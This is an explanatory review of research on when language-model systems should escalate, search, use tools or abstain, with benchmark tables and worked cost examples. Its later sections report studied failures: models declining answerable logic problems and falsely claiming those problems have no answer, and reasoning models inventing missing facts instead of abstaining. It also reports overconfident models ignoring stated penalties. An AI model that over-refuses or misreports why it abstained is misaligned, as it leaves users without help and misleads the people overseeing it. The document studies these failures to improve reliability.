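On TeleMath, escalating questions at random would have produced 3.6 of the 5.3 points gained, and the check's advantage over random escalation was not statistically significant. That comparison covered only the 91 questions that routing had left with cheaper models, while the other two comparisons covered every question. Routing may already have removed the questions that were easiest to identify as likely failures, but 91 questions are too few to be sure. On AIME, escalating the longest answers scored 84.1%, which was better than using the classifier, so a token count would have been enough to choose which answers to escalate.

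### Learning when to stop

A more accurate estimate doesn't always lead to a better decision. In *RLCascadeRouter*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which continuing is worth 0.10 and stopping is worth 0. Estimates of −0.10 for continuing and 0 for stopping lead to the wrong choice, which is to stop. Estimates of 0.25 and 0.15 have a slightly larger squared error but lead to the right choice, because continuing still has the higher estimate.

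Their system therefore learns the decision directly, through reinforcement learning. At each step, its inputs are the query, the latest answer, the models used and the cost so far. It then stops or picks another model, with a maximum of three. During training, it is rewarded for improving the balance between performance and cost. Evidence from before and after an attempt goes into the same decision, without a separate score for answer quality.

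Across ten benchmarks and 13 models, the system averaged 68.8% when trained for performance alone, compared with 67.8% for Avengers-Pro, the best competing router, and 65.1% for GPT-5. In that setting, it cost a third more than Avengers-Pro. When the two had nearly equal performance, the system cost 34.0% less than Avengers-Pro at an average of about 59%, and 20.8% less at about 67%.

The evidence for removing the quality estimator is weaker. When the researchers kept the learned choice of models but used an estimator and threshold to decide when to stop, average performance fell from 68.8% to 67.7% and cost fell by a quarter. With performance and cost weighted equally, learned stopping scored 0.7 points higher and cost 2% more. The researchers didn't compare their system with the closest alternative, the cascade routing of Dekoninck and colleagues. Their system was also given the benchmark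 each query came from, information that ordinary users' requests don't include.

### When a second check adds little

A later check can look accurate and still add nothing to an advance check. Suppose the later check in the 1,000-task example detects only whether a task is hard, so it passes every result on easy tasks and flags every result on hard ones. It would pass 95% of right results (720 of 760) and 33% of wrong ones (80 of 240), close to the original check's 90% and 30%. But if a perfect advance check had already removed the hard tasks, the later check would pass every remaining result. The total cost would stay at 6,800, whereas the original check would reduce it to 5,840.

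A developer can detect this by measuring the later check separately on tasks with similar early estimates. The difficulty baselines that Pishehvar and colleagues used on invented arithmetic and GSM8K serve the same purpose.

Signals that measure different things are more useful together. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combined entropy-based methods with a probe trained to predict correctness. This consistently improved the ranking of answers on three datasets, averaged over four models. On biomedical questions, Ministral 8B could not get its error rate below 15% using entropy alone without abstaining on nearly everything. The combination kept error rates much closer to strict targets. But on another medical dataset, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet its targets.

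The best way to combine signals can also depend on the task. On GSM8K, Pishehvar and colleagues found that adding token probabilities to semantic entropy slightly improved predictions of which escalations would help (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.73). On the arithmetic problems, token probabilities ranked answers worse than chance, and adding them made the predictions worse. A fixed rule can also fail. For example, taking the lower of two agent estimates reduced overconfidence but slightly worsened the ranking.

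Even an informative check may cost more than it saves. In the 1,000-task example, the later check lowers the expected cost of an easy task from 6 units to 4.8, a saving of 1.2. If running the check cost 1.5 units, the system should release results on easy tasks unchecked. With a reliable early estimate and a check at that cost, the best policy is to defer if the chance of success is below about 69%, attempt and check between 69% and 89%, and attempt and release without checking above 89%.

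The early estimate can also help the system choose which check to run. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checks by other models improved accuracy more on tasks that models often solved, while the gain from self-checking was unrelated to how often models solved the task. On some tasks, including Sudoku, checking helped more than the models' success rates would suggest, since a completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was no more useful as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the easiest and hardest problems, where neither improved the results much.

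## When should a model search or use a tool before it answers?

A model should search when the chance of correcting a wrong answer exceeds the chance of spoiling a right one by enough to justify the resources the search uses. Unlike escalation, a tool call leaves the model to write the answer itself, using a result such as a web page or a sum. A search often uses far fewer resources than escalation, so it can be worth trying even when the model is fairly confident. But the model may misread the result or rely on a page about the wrong person.

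*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's need for a tool from the tool's usefulness. A model needs a tool if it would answer badly without one, and the tool is useful if calling it improves the answer. A model that already answers perfectly can't gain from a call, but one that answers badly may not gain either, because a search may find nothing relevant. Usefulness is harder to predict than need because it also depends on what the tool returns and what the model does with it.

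### When even a free search does harm

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 on about 14,000 factual questions, with and without a paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia.

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without search | 17% | 49% |

Always searching raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, but searching only where it helped would have raised it to 51%. The quality of the retrieved paragraph explains much of the difference. The paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the questions where searching corrected a wrong answer, but for only 14% of those where searching made a right answer wrong.

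Let *p* be the chance that the model is right without searching, *g* the chance that a search corrects a wrong answer, and *h* the chance that it spoils a right one. Searching changes the chance of a right answer by (1 − *p*)*g* − *ph*. If a search costs *s* and a wrong answer costs *L*, the model should search when

*p* < (*g* − *s*/*L*)/(*g* + *h*).

For GPT-3, the share of wrong answers that searching corrected (*g*) was 17/66, or 0.26, and the share of right answers that it made wrong (*h*) was 10/34, or 0.29. If those rates were the same for every question, the model should have searched only when its chance of being right without searching was below 47%, even ignoring the time and money a search takes. Better search results and a model that uses them well would raise this threshold. With *g* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.02, it would be 98%, or 96% if the time and money spent on a search were counted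 as a hundredth as bad as an error.

### Three policies for one question

Suppose a user asks where Elsa Varga, an invented botanist with a little-read Wikipedia page, was born. The right answer is Graz.

1. **Always search.** The system sends the question to a search engine, adds the top results to the prompt and has the model answer. If the results include Varga's page, the model can read the answer there. If they describe a footballer with the same name, it may give the footballer's birthplace. The system also searches when someone asks for the capital of France.
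2. **Judge the question first.** The system looks up how many people read Varga's page each month, finds the number below a threshold, and searches. It would skip the search for Marie Curie. This advance check costs almost nothing, but it can miss an obscure fact about a famous person, such as the name of Curie's landlord.
3. **Draft first.** The model writes "Elsa Varga was born in Budapest", and the system looks at the probability of each token. If "Budapest" has a probability of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the system searches and has the model rewrite the sentence. This after-the-fact check costs a draft, but it shows which part is doubtful, which helps in writing the search query.

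The third policy fails if the model gives "Budapest" a probability of 0.9 because Varga is a Hungarian surname. The system then answers with the wrong city without searching. This is a realistic risk, since Mallen and colleagues found that models could guess some facts, such as nationality, from clues in a name.

### Popularity, drafts and markers

Mallen and colleagues built the second policy, measuring popularity by Wikipedia page views and setting a separate threshold for each kind of question, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. For each question, the best version used either a Wikipedia paragraph or a background passage that GPT-3 generated. It reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best fixed policy, and the method could halve the cost of using GPT-3. Smaller models gained little because they could answer so few questions correctly without searching that they had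 to search nearly every time.

FLARE, from *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), applies the third policy to one sentence at a time. The model drafts its next sentence, and if any token's probability falls below a threshold, the system searches and the model rewrites the sentence. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains the model to write special markers in its text. It uses one marker to request a search and others to grade whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports the answer.

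Both did poorly when Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) later compared them in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, using 500 questions from each of five sets. Exact-match accuracy was 25.9% with no search and 28.4% with a search every time. FLARE searched on 99% of questions and scored 20.8%. A sentence can easily contain one improbable token that has nothing to do with a missing fact, so a rule triggered by any such token may lead to a search almost every time. DRAGIN, a refinement that also takes into account the model's attention to each word, searched on 77% and scored 32.7%. The larger Self-RAG model searched on 30% and scored only 8.8%, but it was a different model, and exact matching penalises extra words in an answer.

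Later systems leave more of the decision to the model. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes a progression from systems that search at fixed points, to ones that use triggers like these, to ones such as Search-R1 that learn through reinforcement learning when to search and what to search for.

### Does a draft improve the decision?

*LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features of the question could replace uncertainty about a draft answer. These included page views, the type of question and how often its names appear in a large text collection. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) had tested 27 measures of uncertainty with the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same 500 questions from each of six sets.

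The table compares page views with the uncertainty of the draft's least certain token. It gives accuracy, with the number of searches per 100 questions in brackets. The last column shows an ideal policy that searches exactly when the model's unaided answer is wrong.

| Questions | Never search | Always search | Page views decide | Draft decides | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 49.8% (92) | 50.6% (73) | 60.8% (55) |
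| SQuAD, without its passages | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.2% (100) | 31.2% (100) | 36.0% (82) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% (15) | 65.0% (22) | 73.6% (36) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 35.6% (84) | 37.6% (95) | 50.0% (68) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.0% (94) | 41.4% (99) | 46.0% (71) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% (96) | 10.0% (100) | 16.4% (89) |

Drafting first did as well or better on every set, but by at most two points, or ten questions. It also needed 1.2 to 2.0 model calls per question instead of one, because the model had to answer again after each search. On most of the sets, both triggers searched so often that they barely differed from always searching. The exception was TriviaQA, where the draft trigger beat both fixed policies.

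The ideal policy's leads also show how often searching helps and how often it harms. On TriviaQA, a search corrected 10.0% of answers (the lead over never searching) and spoiled 12.6% (the lead over always searching). On Natural Questions, a search corrected 16.2% and spoiled 11.2%. Neither timing captured much of the possible gain. On Natural Questions, the draft trigger beat always searching by one point, while the ideal policy beat it by 11.

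Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how well each signal predicted whether the model would be right without a search. On the first three sets, where questions usually need a single fact, a classifier that read only the question had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.58, while the average uncertainty of the draft's tokens scored 0.62 to 0.74. On the other three sets, which need several facts, the classifier scored 0.62 to 0.71 and token uncertainty scored 0.64 to 0.70. A classifier may be able to detect from a question's wording that it needs several steps, even if it can't detect whether the model knows a particular fact.

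For questions with several steps, the number of searches mattered more than the timing of the first. On 2WikiMultihopQA, DRAGIN scored 45.6% with about three searches and six model calls per question, compared with 37.4% when the system always searched exactly once. One search based on the original question may not be enough to find where a film's director was born, because the system may first have to find out who directed the film.

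Guo and colleagues compared two later points for deciding whether to search. They trained one model to write a marker whenever it became unsure during its reasoning, and another to state its confidence after answering. The model that searched when its final confidence was low reached 41.6% accuracy and searched on 48% of questions. The model that searched when it wrote the marker reached 40.9% and searched on 61%. Deciding after answering therefore used fewer searches without lowering overall accuracy, although the marker did better on TriviaQA (66.6% against 63.2%). The two models were trained differently, so timing may not explain the gap. Training also made the models better at answering, which accounts for part of their lead over FLARE and DRAGIN.

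A draft answer can also show which questions need no search. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) measures a draft's uncertainty by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens, and releases the draft without searching if the uncertainty is low enough. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, loosening the threshold let more questions skip the search but steadily lowered the accuracy of the released drafts.

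### Needless calls and missing calls

Wu and colleagues asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and other subjects drawn from real chat logs. Each model answered without web search, with compulsory search, and when free to choose whether to search. The table gives average scores out of 1 for five of the models, with the share of questions searched in brackets. The last column gives the score for the better of the compulsory-search and no-search answers, chosen in hindsight.

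| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched, and would have scored 0.13 points higher by searching every time. Llama always searched, although searching helped on only 57% of the questions. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have but chose the wrong questions, searching when it didn't need to and failing to search when it did. The gap between its score and the best score probably overstates the benefit of better choices, because the researchers ran GPT-5.5 with random variation in its answers, and picking the better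 of two varied answers raises the score even if searching makes no difference.

For GPT-OSS-120B, search improved 44% of the 350 answers that had been poor or middling without it, but worsened 32% of the 150 that had been good. Skipping search therefore often left false answers uncorrected, and needless searches often made answers worse as well as wasting time.

Even a calculator can lower a model's accuracy if the model can't use it properly. On arithmetic word problems with large numbers, Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator on 97% of questions and got 2% right. When the researchers allowed only the calls it made on the first 20% of questions, it got 14% right. The calculator gives exact results, but the model still has to enter the right calculation and use the result in its answer.

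Final accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that skips a tool from one that calls it and ignores the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) labels these failures separately on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Some tasks need a value that the model couldn't guess, while others offer the same tools but need no call. The best of 19 models used tools cleanly 86.3% of the time. On the tasks that needed no tool, Llama 3.1 70B was 89 percentage points less accurate than the similarly sized Qwen2.5 72B, because the Llama models tended to call a tool every time.

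A confidence score may not show that the model ignored a search or tool result. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that standard uncertainty measures can fail to rise when the evidence contradicts the answer. If Varga's page gives Graz and the model still answers Budapest, its confidence could stay high, so the system should compare the answer with the page directly.

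### Instructions and internal signals

Telling a model to make fewer tool calls, in order to avoid needless ones, can lower its accuracy. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six Qwen and Llama models on 2,250 tasks, which ranged from simple sums and well-known facts to trillion-scale arithmetic and invented facts that the models could only look up. By default, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that tools were expensive cut calls by an average of 0.46 per task but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, with the largest drop on the hard tasks, where the models needed the tools.

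Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool didn't reliably help. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, because the models described the tool call they were going to make but didn't produce a valid one.

The models' activations gave a better signal. Sun and colleagues trained a linear probe on 900 tasks to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would fail without a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. The system then started the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool" and let it continue. This reduced tool calls by 38%, or 0.48 per task, and accuracy by only 1.7 points. The probe took less than a millisecond. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers also tried asking the model whether it could do the task without a tool. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 87.1%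 with this method and 90.4% with the probe.

Two earlier papers present similar ideas. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) introduced MeCo, which decides whether to use a tool based on a score read from the model's internal state. This is considerably more accurate than relying on the model's own "yes" or "no". *SMART* (2025) works on individual steps instead of whole questions. Its training set has more than 3,000 questions, with each solution split into steps the model can do from memory and steps that need a tool.

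The probe scored high partly because the easy and hard tasks differ so visibly. On six sets of ordinary search questions, probes trained on each set had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.84. They scored 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on Natural Questions, while the draft uncertainty measured by Moskvoretskii and colleagues scored 0.72 and 0.62. The two measurements used different models, but the comparison suggests that a system with access to a model's activations may not need a draft to decide whether to search.

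The probe's effect on search questions is harder to interpret. On 250 HotpotQA questions, it cut searches from 802 to 404 and raised accuracy from 26.0% to 28.8%. But an instruction to always use the tool also cut searches, to 367, and left accuracy at 26.0%. The model searched about three times per question by default, so much of the probe's reduction could come from stopping repeated searches rather than from skipping search on questions that didn't need it. On Natural Questions, the probe cut searches by only 6% and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

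### Searching for answers that don't exist

Some questions have no answer to find, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" or a question about who won a future World Cup. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. It also doubled the computation used per correct response, counting appropriate abstentions as correct.

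Searching more can make a model worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions, partly because pages seldom indicate that a question has no answer. When all the retrieved documents suggested that a question was unanswerable, models abstained about 90% of the time or more. They abstained less than 20% of the time when all the documents seemed to support an answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that the question had no answer, so more searching tends to bring in more material that looks like an answer. When the researchers let o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but it kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones.

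An advance check can prevent some of these searches. When six models first judged whether a question had an answer, correct abstentions rose from 50.2% to 61.5%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Telling the models that they could abstain lowered accuracy by the same amount and raised correct abstentions to 60.2%, but saved more computation. If correct answers and correct abstentions count equally, that instruction improves the overall score only when more than about 13% of the questions are unanswerable.

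## What goes wrong when a model defers too often or too rarely?

Most changes to a deferral rule, including telling a model that it may abstain, trade one kind of error for another. Before attempting a task, the model can defer one it would have done correctly or start one it has no real chance of completing. After the attempt, it can reject a correct result or release a wrong one.

The table shows who bears the cost of each error and how anyone would notice it. Its figures are based on the earlier worked example, where an attempt costs 2, deferring costs 10 and releasing a wrong result costs 40. Each figure in the table is the extra cost compared with the right decision.

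| Error | Extra cost | Who pays | How it comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring a doable task beforehand | 8 | The helper, or the user if nobody takes over | Someone attempts the task with the same system anyway |
| Starting a hopeless task | 2 | Whoever pays for the computation, and the user who waits | The log shows an attempt followed by a deferral |
| Rejecting a correct result | 10 | The helper, or the user if nobody takes over | Someone compares the rejected result with the helper's |
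| Releasing a wrong result | 30 | Whoever relies on the result | Something breaks, or a user complains |

Starting a hopeless task adds a penalty of only 2 if a later check catches the failure, but 32 if the system releases the result.

Frequent small errors can do as much harm as rare large ones. In the 1,000-task example with both checks, the system releases 24 wrong results and rejects 72 correct ones, and each group adds 720 to the total penalty. It also declines 40 hard tasks that it would have completed, which adds 320, and starts 80 easy tasks that fail, which adds 160.

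The system declined all 200 hard tasks because each had a 20% chance of success. Forty of them would have succeeded, but there was no way to tell in advance which ones, so declining them was an error only in hindsight. To judge a deferral rule, a developer should compare the success rate among declined tasks with the minimum rate required to attempt a task, rather than count each one that would have succeeded as an error.

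### Why over-deferral goes unseen

Someone who receives a wrong result may notice the mistake, and a developer can check a rejected result later. But if the system declines a task before attempting it, there is no result to check. A developer can count the declined tasks in the log but can't tell from it how many the system would have done correctly.

The only direct way to measure this loss is to attempt a random sample of the declined tasks anyway, without showing the results to users. Suppose a developer samples 50 of the 200 hard tasks and the system completes 10. The estimated success rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. That is well below the 61% needed to make an attempt followed by the imperfect check worthwhile, so the system is right to decline these tasks. The 50 attempts use 100 units, plus whatever grading requires. If the system escalated the tasks,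 graders can use the helper's answers as a reference. If it abstained, someone has to find the right answers before grading.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave GPT-5-mini 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA. With no instructions about guessing, it declined 63.2% of them, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. When told never to abstain, it declined 1.5%, but its correct answers rose only to 21.8%, while its wrong answers rose to 76.7%.

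Answering about another 62% of the questions therefore added only 6 percentage points of correct answers, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right. The figure is approximate because some answers to the other questions may also have changed. GPT-5-mini was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong. It was better off declining them unless a wrong answer does less than about a tenth as much harm as a right one does good.

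A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini over GPT-5-mini. In the same test, o4-mini declined 2.6% of the questions, answered 20.6% correctly and got 76.8% wrong. It was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining, so an unsure model can raise its score only by guessing. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose ones that defer too rarely.

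### Accepting work that will fail

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models would turn down work when failure cost them money. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for solving one Python problem. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one lost $1, and declining earned nothing. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, along with the model's solutions and whether they had passed. The prompt also told the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

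The researchers chose the problems so that half were doable, drawing from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible orders of doable and impossible contracts. If a model accepts a share *A* of the doable contracts and a share *B* of the impossible ones, its average profit per contract is (*A* − *B*)/2 dollars. Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does accepting half at random. A model that accepts every doable contract and no impossible ones earns 50 cents per contract, while one that accepts 70% of the doable contracts and 30% of the impossible ones earns 20 cents.

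GPT-4.1 hardly changed its confidence or its decisions as the failures accumulated, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept fewer contracts, about half by the fifth one, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at telling doable problems from impossible ones. It could rank them to some extent from the start, but had accepted too many for the ranking to help much.

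The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly by accepting fewer. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, and several smaller models became worse at ranking the problems. On average, every model still predicted success on more than half of the contracts, even though it had seen failures on about half of the mix of doable and impossible contracts.

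The models' decisions were nevertheless consistent with their own estimates. For each model, the researchers found the confidence level that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, allowing it to vary with how much money the model had. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. A model that only maximised profit would accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. The models were more cautious, which partly made up for their overconfidence. The use of a cut-off also explains how a small fall in Sonnet 3.5's confidence could cause a large fall in the number of contracts it accepted.

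The test may make ranking look easier than it usually is, because it left out problems that some models solved and others failed. The models also learned the outcomes only of contracts they accepted, so a model that began deferring too often would have received no evidence of its mistake.

### Answering questions that have no answer

A model can also defer too rarely by answering a question that nobody could answer from the information given. For example, a dog's owner might say that a drug is prescribed at 5 milligrams per kilogram and ask how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight, but it may assume one and state a dose.

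*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The questions that called for abstention included ones with missing information, false premises, no known answer or an answer that had changed since training. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and on a sample it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

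Abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost nonexistent on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly any better. On average, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. Models were usually right when they abstained, so the main problem was that they deferred too rarely.

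Training a model to reason made this worse. The researchers compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have, including in mathematics and science. The researchers tested those subjects by removing the background information from problems in GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU, leaving only the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

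More reasoning did not improve s1.1's abstention either. As its reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention on the unanswerable ones stayed about the same or fell, depending on the dataset. Results for o1 were mixed. In another model family, Tülu 3, the training stage that rewards verifiably correct answers also reduced abstention. One likely reason is that such training rewards definite answers and gives the model little practice with unanswerable questions.

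The models' reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final replies, which often gave a definite answer anyway. A system that checks only the final reply would miss this doubt. But when the judge read the reasoning too, it also counted more answers as abstentions when none was needed. A system prompt that described when to abstain made the models abstain more often, without many more needless abstentions. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

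### Abstaining because the option is there

Giving a model the option to abstain can also make it abstain on questions it could have answered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a set of facts and asked whether a conclusion was true or false, then asked again with "Unknown" as a third option. Each of the 1,000 conclusions was definitely true or false. A later version reports results for three 2026 models on both computer-generated logic problems (FLD) and human-written ones (FOLIO).

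| Model | Problems | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

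When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the new word nearly as often, and one model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The choice was not random, since in three repeated runs the models abstained every time on 66% of the questions where they had abstained before. On ordinary questions with four possible answers, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

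The researchers then required the models to answer the questions they had abstained on. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models whether they had abstained because they were unable to answer or because the question was unanswerable. The models chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every question could be answered from the facts.

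The models may have been able to solve only about a third of these questions, even though they got 66% right. If they worked out a share *s* and guessed the rest, they would get *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 right, which equals 66% when *s* is 32%. The questions they abstained on were also harder than average, since their accuracy on all 1,000 questions was about 79% without the extra option.

Whether abstaining was a mistake depends on how bad a deferral is compared with a wrong answer. At 66% accuracy, answering is better only if a deferral is more than about a third as bad. In the worked example it is a quarter as bad, so the system should defer on all these questions if it cannot tell which ones the model got right. A better check could let it answer those. Ling and colleagues ran a separate classifier on the models' reasoning, and it identified 40.6% of the abstentions as following reasoning that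 had reached the correct answer.

When a model can't solve a problem but reports that the problem has no answer, the false explanation could do more harm than the abstention. The system may tell the user that no answer exists and stop there. If the model had reported that it couldn't solve the problem, the system would have had a reason to pass it to a stronger model or a person.

The effect appears to come largely from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the Gemma 4 family, tuned versions of the small models chose "Unknown" much more often than the untuned versions, but the difference mostly disappeared in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters. The three models in the table are all small or fast versions, so the largest models may abstain less often.

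### Do models act on their own confidence?

The models that took coding contracts acted on their own estimates, but the stakes were always the same, so a model with one fixed cut-off would have passed even if it could not adjust to a higher penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% likely to be right when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% likely when the penalty is 100.

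The ten models answered nearly every question even at the highest penalties, and directly instructing them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. The researchers also calculated how the models would have scored if a simple rule had decided whether to answer each question, based on the model's stated confidence and the penalty. The table shows results for five models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. Scores are scaled for the size of the penalty and averaged over penalties of 10 or more. A model that abstained on every question would score 0.

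| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched it | Score, model decides | Score, rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Applying the rule improved every model's score, but none rose above 0. The models were still so overconfident that never answering would have scored better. An outside rule can make a model act on its confidence, but it can't make that confidence accurate.

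Some stronger models respond to the stakes, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit they would get for abstaining on SimpleQA. All four abstained more as the credit rose, but when abstaining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, they would have scored higher by declining every question.

However, a higher abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is following the stated rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the same kind of rule on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Under each rule, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above the stated threshold. In some prompts, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 short factual questions.

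| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed abstention with the line and slightly lowered it without the line. Without the line, some versions declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one version. A threshold rule can't produce this pattern if the model's confidence in an answer stays the same. The threshold in the prompt might have changed the model's confidence, but that would also make its decisions hard to predict.

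Adding the line made the model defer too often instead of too rarely. Without it, all 12 versions scored worse at the 75% threshold than if they had declined every question. With it, they answered only 7% of questions at the 50% threshold and got 82% of those right. Moon compared this with a rule outside the model that used a rescaled P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that its proposed answer is correct. Under that rule, the model answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. The rule scored higher because the model answered many more questions that it was more likely to get right than wrong.

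The models had trouble applying the threshold even when they didn't have to estimate their chance of being right. Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they answered questions themselves with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

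Developers should therefore test whether a model abstains on the right questions, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues did, and whether it adjusts when the stakes change.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold that works well can become wrong when the tasks change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gets 80% of a company's questions right, and the developer releases answers whose scores correspond to at least a 75% chance of being right. The questions then get harder, and the model gets only half of them right. If the distribution of scores among right answers stays the same, and so does the distribution among wrong answers, an answer at the old cut-off now has only a 43% chance of being right.

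On the easier questions, the odds that an answer is right start at 4 to 1, and a score at the cut-off lowers them to 3 to 1, or 75%. The score therefore multiplies the odds by 0.75. On the harder questions the odds start at 1 to 1, so by Bayes' rule the same score lowers them to 0.75 to 1, or 43%, and the system defers too rarely. It defers too often if the developer sets the cut-off at 75% on the harder questions and the easier ones return, because an answer then needs a 92% chance of being right before the system releases it.

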